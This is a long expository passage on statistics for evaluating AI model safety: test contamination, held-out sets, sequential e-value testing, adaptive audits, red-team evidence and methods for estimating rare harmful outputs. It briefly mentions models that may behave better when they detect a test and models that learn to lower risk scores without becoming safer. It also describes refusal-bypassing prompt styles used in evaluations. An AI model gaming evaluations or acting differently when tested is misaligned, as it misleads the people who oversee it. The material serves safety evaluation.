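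### When the test is in the training data

Contamination occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Developers can cause it unintentionally, because they train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests are published.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular public test of school mathematics, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match it. Human solvers completed an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set wasn't harder, but some models scored up to 8% lower on it. Models more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems.

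The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues think a general ability to solve such problems is a more likely explanation than developers keeping the test out of the training data. Fixing known failures in the training loop can likewise produce a real improvement, but developers need fresh cases to show it.

Developers can also learn a test's style without seeing its exact questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users type a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The rules allowed Meta to publish the best result and withhold the rest, which produces a winner's curse. The Arena also gave some companies far more data than others. In a controlled experiment,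 raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a competitor on the ranking. The gain may be real for people who use the Arena, but it is weak evidence of improvement for other users.

Measurements on safety tests are newer and harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before a chatbot answers them. The most accurate one, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, at 6.5 percentage points.

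Contamination probably explains only part of the larger drop. Many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as business or research tasks, which made them harder to recognize. The public prompts also included hundreds of harmless requests, while the new set had only ten. Even a guardrail that blocks nothing would classify harmless requests correctly.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector of prompt attacks had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 cases it had not seen, where it caught no attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The 200 cases came from JailbreakBench, which lists harmful and harmless requests rather than the elaborate prompts that attackers typically write, so the detector may have faced a different task as well as new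 examples.

In July 2026, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compared 14 language models on an older public safety test and a rewritten version of it. Scores run from 0, for full compliance with every harmful request, to 1, for refusing them all. With the same automatic grader and only English prompts, the average score was 0.06 lower on the rewritten test. Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49. Two models kept perfect scores only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The new prompts were written to be more realistic, and some include an appeal to authority meant to get past refusals. The drop could therefore come from harder prompts, from models that had adapted to the old ones, or both.

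None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of reuse as cleanly as the Kaggle study does. To isolate it for safety tests, a developer would have to randomly split one set of prompts in half, tune its model on one half, and publish the failure rates on both.

### Keeping test cases unseen

The simplest protection is for the developer to set some cases aside at random, before anyone looks at them, as a held-out set. The developer can use the rest as often as it likes, but it opens the held-out set only after it has finished changing the model. If the model then passes, the ordinary bounds apply. If the model fails and the developer reads the failures, those cases become development data, and the next version needs new held-out cases.

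A held-out set can last longer if the developer learns less from it. Suppose somebody else runs the test, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. The developer may change the model after each failure, but every result before the first pass is a "fail", so ten rounds involve only ten possible models instead of 1,023. It is therefore enough to divide the 5% chance of a false pass by ten. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the held-out set then needs 5,296 clean cases instead of 2,995, and it can judge up to ten successive versions. That is far fewer than the 138 million cases Thresholdout needs, but the developer isn't told what went wrong, so it would need a good development set of its own to find the problems. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general form of this result for a method they call SparseValidate.

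Test cases are hard to keep secret, because an outside tester who uses a company's API has to send the prompts to that company's servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that providers usually don't train on such data, but kept a few finished problems out of the test in case the rest leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 so that others could inspect it.

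An outside custodian can keep the cases away from the people who train the model. In July, NIST (2026) launched such a program, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organizations contribute unpublished data and a task, developers submit models but never get access to the data, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from a single model, and it is meant to grow to hundreds of tests.

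So far, the program has produced no evidence about harmful behavior. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the three tests cover images of quantum dots (641 trials), human genome variants (10,000) and public safety events (3,000). NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks. The same arrangement could work for safety tests, but the custodian would have to limit how often a developer can submit and how much detail it gets back. Otherwise the developer could still use the scores to overfit to the test cases without seeing them.

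*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organizations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Outsiders can't check whether hidden prompts are realistic or whether the grader made mistakes. A custodian could reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the cases and retiring them from the test, or by releasing each set after its last use.

Writing fresh cases for every release avoids most of these difficulties, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. The results from *AIR-BENCH Live* show how much a new set of prompts can change the picture:

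| Model | Score on the 2024 prompts | Score on the rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Kimi K2 was ahead of both Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 on the old prompts and behind both on the new ones. A developer that tested last year's model on the old set and this year's on the new set couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the test. Running both models on the new set solves this, as long as the old model is still available and nobody has used the new cases to tune either one. The developer can keep the old set to check that known failures haven't returned, and calculate its upper bound from the new cases alone.

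## Testing that changes course as results arrive

The rule of three assumes that testers fix the number of cases before they start, but they often check results along the way and stop when they are satisfied. Red teams, testers who search for failures, choose each prompt after seeing how the model responded to the last one. Both are sensible ways to save money or find problems, but the usual bounds on the failure rate don't hold for either.

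### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time. It runs 299 cases and releases the model if none fails. Otherwise it extends the test to 473 cases and allows one failure in total, then to 628 and allows two, and so on. Each test on its own would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% at most 5% of the time. But because each extension gives the model another chance, by my calculation the probability that such a model passes rises to 7.6% with one extension, 9.3% with two and 12.8% with five. If the developer keeps extending the test indefinitely, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time is certain to pass eventually.

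Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that if researchers repeatedly test a trial's data at the 5% level, the chance of finding a false difference between two equally good treatments is 19% with ten tests and 53% with 1,000. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had their results analysed while still running, and most had no rule for when to stop.

People who check their results as they arrive and then decide whether to collect more data rarely think of it as cheating. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known psychology study of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion. The team tested about 25 people, then ten more, then seven, then five, and checked for an effect each time. The lead author recalled that this had seemed like a way to save money.

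If testers decide in advance how many times they will look at the results, they can use a stricter significance level at each look. Pocock's level is 1.58% per look with five looks and 1.06% with ten. These levels are less strict than dividing 5% by the number of looks, as one would for a list of separate metrics, because successive looks share most of their data. Pocock reanalysed one lymphoma trial as if it had five planned looks. The result at the last look was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so the apparent advantage of one drug combination remained inconclusive.

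### Why a search can't measure an average

When testers choose cases based on earlier results, the share of cases that fail may not reflect how often the model fails in use. Suppose a model handles 999 of 1,000 equally common types of request perfectly and always fails on the last type, so its failure rate is 0.1%. One red-teamer finds the weak spot on the 20th attempt, spends the next 80 attempts exploring it, and reports 81 failures in 100. Another makes 100 attempts without finding it and reports no failures. Neither result is a reliable estimate of the failure rate, and a thousand more attempts by the same two people wouldn't necessarily produce a better one.

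*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the percentage of successful attacks estimates a defined quantity only if the testers specify a distribution of harmful goals and the conditions of the attack. A red team that follows its hunches has no such distribution, so its success rate does not estimate a defined quantity.

Adaptive selection can still give a valid average when a computer chooses the cases and records the probability of each choice. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that favours cases likely to be informative but leaves every remaining case at least 40% of the chance it would have in a random draw. It corrects for the uneven chances by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be chosen. On three public benchmarks, it needed 54–62% fewer labelled cases than random selection with a standard method to get an interval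 five percentage points wide. Without the weights, the estimates were off by one to two points. Ordinary red-team exercises can't use this correction because nobody knows how likely a human red-teamer was to type a particular prompt.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

One reproducible failure proves that the model can fail that way. This refutes a claim that the model never fails, but not a claim that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. A search that finds no failures proves neither claim, because the model may fail on inputs the testers didn't try.

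For claims about a rate, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure, provided the cases are drawn at random. Kaur compares two candidate failure rates, one twice the other, using 520 cases. There, a clean result shifts the odds more than exactly one failure in the 520 cases does only if the higher rate is above about 0.13%.

Kaur counts a whole red-team campaign as one trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial, and a second trial requires a different person to start again with no knowledge of the first. How much we learn from a campaign that finds no failure depends on how likely such a campaign is to find one in an unsafe model and how likely it is to find one in an acceptable model.

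Suppose a red-team campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and the decision-maker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe. If the campaign finds no failure, that probability falls to 10%. If the campaign would instead find a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the probability falls only to 40%. A red team that can break almost any model is useful for finding problems, but one unsuccessful campaign by that team is weak evidence that the model is safe.

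To estimate the first probability, a developer can give the red team reference models that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how many the testers catch. If a team finds the flaw in ten out of ten reference models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%, so it could still miss about one flaw in four. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 successes out of 59. The estimate also applies to the real model only if its flaws are no harder to find than those in the reference models, and they may be harder to find if the real model behaves better when it detects a test.

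Software testers face a similar question when they feed a program many automatically generated inputs and nothing breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behavior as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. The estimate is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs, so 20 such species in 10,000 inputs would give 0.2%. If no input has exposed an error, the estimate also bounds the chance that the next one will. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts this assurance to attackers whose resources are similar to the testers' or smaller and whose tools are no better, so a two-week search by ten contractors gives no such assurance against thousands of users who have a year.

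### Betting against a hypothesis

Testers who want to stop whenever they like need a different kind of test, such as one based on an e-process, which measures evidence as the money held by someone betting against a hypothesis. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets everything they have on each new result, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to them if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the tester suspects that the true figure is 70%. Each result multiplies the stake by its probability under the suspicion divided by its probability at 90%:

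- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3.
- A pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

If the model succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the expected stake stays the same. If the model is better than that, the expected stake shrinks. No choice of when to stop can raise the expected stake above its starting value of 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If that chance were higher, a bettor who planned to stop at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average.

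The tester therefore rejects the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20. Three failures in a row bring it to 27. Four failures and five passes bring it to about 23, unless it reached 20 earlier. If the model really succeeds 70% of the time, reaching 20 takes a little over 20 cases on average.

The tester has to choose each bet before seeing the result. Otherwise anyone could win by betting on failures that had already happened. A poor guess about the alternative can't cause false alarms, but it can keep the test from rejecting a false hypothesis. With the bet above, the stake tends to shrink when the true success rate is between about 81% and 90%, even though the hypothesis is false.

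A developer can also bet in the other direction to show that a model is safe. It takes "the failure rate is at least 1%" as the hypothesis and bets on a rate of 0.1%. Each pass multiplies the stake by about 1.009 and each failure divides it by ten. With independent random cases, it needs:

| Failures so far | Cases needed if fixed in advance | Cases needed with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
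| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,609 |

The developer can check after every case and extend the test as often as it likes, and the chance of a false pass stays at or below 5%. If no case fails, this flexibility requires only 11% more cases. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that the number of extra cases depends on how well the bet matches the true rate and how long the monitoring continues. A bet on 0.5% instead of 0.1% would require 595 clean cases, but each failure would then add only about 140.

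Stopping early can also reduce the number of test cases needed. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, the best fixed test takes 280 tosses. A sequential test that stops once the evidence is strong enough either way takes about 138 on average.

Different teams can continue the same bet by multiplying their results. If the developer's own test ends at 5 and an outside laboratory's test on new cases ends at 6, the combined result is 30. If another laboratory had tested in between and ended at 0.5, the combined result would be 15, and the developer couldn't leave that test out. Testers can also use bets to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever testing stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*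 (2026) recommends confidence sequences because an ordinary interval may miss the true value too often when testers use the results to decide when to stop.

### An audit with two hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of betting to searches for failures. They test whether the model has a weak area large enough to matter, such as chemistry questions or notes about housing, rather than estimating its average failure rate.

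At each step the auditor chooses a subgroup of cases, draws one at random from it, and scores the response. A subgroup counts only if it makes up at least a set share of all cases, which was 5% in the experiments. It is a failure mode if the model's average score on it is below a threshold q. The audit tests two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the average score is at least q in every subgroup of sufficient size.
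- **The auditor's hypothesis:** by case number m, the search will have settled on subgroups where the average score is below q, and it will stay on such subgroups.

The bet against the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode works like the example with 90% and 70%. If the hypothesis is true, every subgroup the auditor could choose has a success rate of at least q, so no choice of subgroups can make the expected stake grow. The auditor can therefore follow hunches, change strategy and stop at any time. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the model has a failure mode.

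The bet against the auditor's hypothesis starts only at case m and grows as the model keeps passing. When the stake reaches 20, the model passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the hypothesis before case m, because a search that will find a failure mode at case 40 may look exactly like one that will never find any for the first 39 cases.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because a search can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore test each at the full 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. Both hypotheses are false when the model has a failure mode but the auditor keeps missing it. The model then passes, and the pass is statistically correct because it means only that this particular search didn't succeed.

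Zhou and colleagues need an auditor with an asymptotically consistent strategy to turn a pass into a claim about the whole model. With such a strategy, whenever a failure mode exists, the average score in the chosen subgroups eventually settles below q. In the limit of infinite m, the model's hypothesis is then true exactly when the auditor's is false.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated models whose accuracy the researchers set. In the worst model, accuracy was between 25% and 40% on chemistry, but at or above the 85% threshold on biology and physics. An automated auditor learned from each result which questions the model was likely to get wrong, and could use up to 250 cases. The bet against the auditor's hypothesis started at case 40.

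The learning auditor found the failure modes much more often than strategies fixed in advance. The most successful betting method estimated the failure rate as results arrived and allowed for an early period when the auditor was still looking in the wrong places. An auditor that already knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Fixed strategies often passed the flawed models, and Zhou and colleagues warn that these passes could be mistaken for evidence of robustness.

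They also audited a real system that used a language model to extract information about patients' lives from 81 clinical notes, in 28 categories such as housing and substance use. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below an 83% threshold. The auditor started with no information about the accuracy of any category, but concentrated on the weak ones as results arrived.

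These results support the claim that an audit can detect a weakness from as few as 20 observations, but only a large and obvious one. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and the 11 weak categories made up 39% of the clinical comparisons. Dangerous failures in a released language model may affect a tiny share of requests, and testers may not know where to look for them.

### How good the auditor has to be

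Zhou and colleagues note that random sampling combined with a suitable learning method can satisfy asymptotic consistency. But that condition only guarantees success eventually, and a developer has to decide after a finite number of cases. An auditor with no idea where the weakness is has to explore at random. To have a 95% chance of drawing even one case from a subgroup, the auditor needs 59 random cases if the subgroup makes up 5% of requests and 2,995 if it makes up 0.1%, and one case may not be enough to recognize the problem. For rare weaknesses, an auditor without good prior knowledge therefore needs about as many cases as the rule of three would require.

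A stricter threshold also means the model needs more clean results to pass. With q at 85%, each clean result can multiply the stake against the auditor's hypothesis by at most 1/0.85, so the model needs at least 19 of them from case m onwards. If the developer tolerates failures on only 0.1% of requests in any subgroup, q is 99.9% and the minimum rises to 2,995. Adaptive testing can find a serious weakness with far fewer cases, but it doesn't greatly reduce the number needed to show that failures are rare.

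Red teams usually write their own prompts instead of drawing them from real requests, which weakens the conclusion further. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure mode found this way may be rarer among real requests than the auditor assumes, and that a pass applies only to the kinds of cases the auditor can generate. They suggest setting m to the number of cases a typical user might try. That seems reasonable for checking whether ordinary users will run into a problem, but someone trying to misuse the model may try far more cases.

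## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A test with a few thousand cases will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, whether evaluators draw the cases at random or search for weak spots. Evaluators can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure instead of recording whether one response passed.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a single response to it contains the failure. Two prompts can both pass a test that samples one response each, even if one produces a harmful response once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. If every user sends one prompt and gets one response, the failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts in the population.

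### What repeated sampling finds

The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to send the same prompt many times. The repeats are independent for a claim about that one prompt, so the ordinary bounds apply. They add little evidence for a claim about all prompts, because in that case they form a cluster.

Besides Olmo-3-7B, Angell and colleagues tested four other small open models on the same 313 harmful prompts, none of which used tricks to get past refusals:

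| Model | Prompts with a harmful response, one attempt without random word choice | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column isn't a failure rate, so a model could have a high figure there and still refuse nearly every time. For example, a prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts.

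False flags could also inflate the 74%. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, 63% of prompts that drew only safe responses would appear to have failed. The Olmo result makes this unlikely as the main explanation, because the same grader flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of the prompts. That would put its false-flag rate on Olmo's responses at about one in 50,000 at most. Llama's responses might be harder to grade, but false flags could explain the 74% only if Llama's refusals were much harder to grade.

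An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings for each of 309 requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated elicitation probability of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%. When they took 100 responses per prompt for 100 of the requests, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful response, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

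Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. The table required more than three million responses per model, and a prompt that produced no harmful response in 10,000 attempts could still have a 0.03% chance of producing one on each attempt.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers sample responses from a version of the tested model that they have altered to refuse less. This version fails more often, so they correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

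Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the substitute gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful responses:

P = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

This is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over responses from the substitute. With k such responses, the estimate is therefore:

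estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Evaluators weight each harmful response by p(x)/q(x) instead of counting it as one failure. They can calculate this weight because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful responses, A and B:

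| Response | Tested model | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response A | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |
| Harmful response B | 0.02% | 5% | 0.004 |
| Safe responses | 99.9% | 55% | not needed |

An evaluator takes 100 responses from the substitute and gets A 43 times and B four times. The estimate is (43 × 0.002 + 4 × 0.004)/100, or 0.102%, close to the true value of 0.1%. The standard error of such an estimate is about 12% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 71,000 responses to be as precise, and 100 ordinary responses would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

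The savings on real models were smaller. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. On harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, it helped most when failures were rarest. However, the comparison on harmful prompts left out prompts that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary attempts, since there was nothing to compare the estimate with. Nobody has confirmed estimates such as one in eight million by direct sampling.

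### Failures that the substitute doesn't produce

Importance sampling can badly underestimate a failure rate if the substitute fails in different ways from the tested model. Suppose the prompt above also has a harmful response C, which the tested model gives 0.1% of the time and the substitute only once in 100,000 attempts. The true elicitation probability is now 0.2%. But 100 responses from the substitute will almost never include C, so an evaluator who runs the test once will probably report around 0.1%, half the true value, with no sign of a problem in the data. About once in 1,000 repetitions, C will appear with a weight of 100 and push the estimate above 100%. These rare overestimates keep the estimate correct on average.

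If the substitute can never produce C, the estimate stays too low no matter how many responses the evaluator samples. Angell and colleagues can avoid this by blending the substitute with the original model, which gives every possible response some chance of appearing, though that chance may still be far too small to matter in a test of realistic size.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen. They used a substitute tuned to a strict definition of toxicity to estimate how often a tiny story-writing model would produce a toxic story. The estimate was 3% too high. They then widened the definition and reused the responses. The true probability rose to 0.029%, but the estimate rose only to 0.012%, about 58% too low, because the substitute rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. A developer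 that revises its harm policy after a test would face the same problem.

Long responses make the weights less stable. If the substitute's probability for each token is 5% below the tested model's, the weight of a 100-token response is about 170. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) identify this compounding across tokens as a central difficulty, along with substitutes that concentrate on the easiest failures to find. Their method estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion on two small models. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. They chose events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as whether particular tokens appear, so the results don't show that the method would be as accurate for harmful advice.

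Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell and colleagues' method requires examples of the failure in order to build and tune the substitute. Those examples may be the hardest thing to get when nobody has seen the failure.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Liu and colleagues avoid a substitute altogether. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, takes every token from the tested model but spends more effort on responses that seem to be heading towards a failure:

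1. It starts many responses and pauses them at regular intervals.
2. It groups the unfinished responses by how they are developing.
3. It copies some responses in the rarer groups and drops some in the common ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its share of the total.
4. At the end, it adds up the weights of the harmful responses.

Suppose ten of 1,000 unfinished responses look likely to end in failure. The method might continue 500 copies of those ten and 500 copies of the other 990. The first group still carries only 1% of the total weight, so each failure in it adds 0.002% to the estimated failure rate instead of 0.1%. A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. On one story prompt, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, the best grouping was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while grouping by toxicity score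 alone was less than half as efficient.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure for the two methods is an average of five runs with 1,024 responses:

| Harmful requests | 10,000 ordinary responses | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
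| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Weighted Ensemble came closer in all three categories, but these failures are too common to be a good test of either method. By my calculation, five ordinary runs of the same size would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true values. Weighted Ensemble's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, so it did no better overall than ordinary sampling.

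A related method works without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses, which waste computing power. The method finds a length that 10% of responses exceed, explores prompts similar to those that caused them, and repeats the process at greater lengths. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the steps were:

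- 10% of responses exceeded 878 tokens.
- 10% of those exceeded 1,719 tokens.
- 10% of those exceeded 8,118 tokens.
- 33.5% of those reached 20,000 tokens.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have produced only one or two such responses. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed procedure generated the prompts as strings of tokens from a small model's vocabulary, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. One open model's estimate fell from 55% to 0.9% when the strings came from a different source. The method also needs a measure of how close a response came to the failure. Length is a natural measure, but a refusal may not show how close the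 model came to helping.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The methods described so far produce rare failures on purpose, which can be risky if the failure is severe. Extrapolation estimates how much worse the worst prompt will be in a large deployment than in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its extrapolation on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

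They begin by converting each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow a simple pattern. If S is the fraction of prompts that score above a given level, then for high scores:

ln S = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst result among n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert that score back to a probability.

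Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. With one response per prompt, this test would almost certainly find no failures. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
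| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's failure probability by a third, so the probability rises from 10^−4 to 10^−2.67 and then to 10^−1.78. A test in which even the worst prompt almost never failed can therefore imply that a large deployment will include prompts that fail quite often.

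Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a set of n prompts. The first is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, which they call worst-query risk. The second is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a limit. The third is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to fail.

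The forecasts were tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

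The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a bell curve. A developer that treated the line's forecasts as upper bounds would still be wrong in about a third of cases.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling. This understates the chance of a harmful answer, because the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those that contained a substance-specific keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could provide better inputs for these forecasts. Angell and colleagues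 used their estimates from 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% would also have had rewordings in the 30%.

### When the line misses the worst prompts

The forecast assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, and that the line continues beyond the test. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, so the line will describe only the ordinary prompts. A deployment with ten million prompts will include about 100 with the trick.

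In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that forecasts can fail on real prompts too. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though deployment had only about eight times as many prompts (2,050).

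They divide the forecast error into parts with different causes:

- Chance variation in the highest scores makes the line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.
- If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction.
- If a rare kind of risky prompt is missing from the test, the forecast is too low.

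A larger test reduces the chance of missing a rare kind of prompt, but no formula can recover information about prompts that the test doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. They recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training, since a model can learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

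### Adding up harmful responses

Another approach gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on chance. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, where each branch adds a token with a known probability. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of the ones they find. If a search finds three different harmful responses with probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 in a million, the elicitation probability must be at least 0.4 in a million, because any harmful responses the search missed can only raise the total. The search can therefore use guesses about where to find harmful responses quickly, since the bound remains valid even if bad guesses make it lower.

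In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search generated only 1,000 tokens and found a lower bound of about 0.4 in a million on the probability of a harmful response. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero and its Clopper-Pearson upper bound was 5.2%. That upper bound implies only about 70 complete responses, so we can't tell much from this experiment about how the methods would compare with a realistic budget. For Phi-4, on a different prompt, the search found a lower bound of about two in 100 trillion.

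A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. If a developer tolerates an elicitation probability of at most one in ten million on the Llama prompt, the bound of four in ten million proves that the model exceeds this limit, so no confidence level is needed. The lower bound for Phi-4 doesn't show that Phi-4 is safer. Its elicitation probability could be close to the bound, or it could be 1%, with most of the harmful responses in parts of the tree that the search didn't reach.

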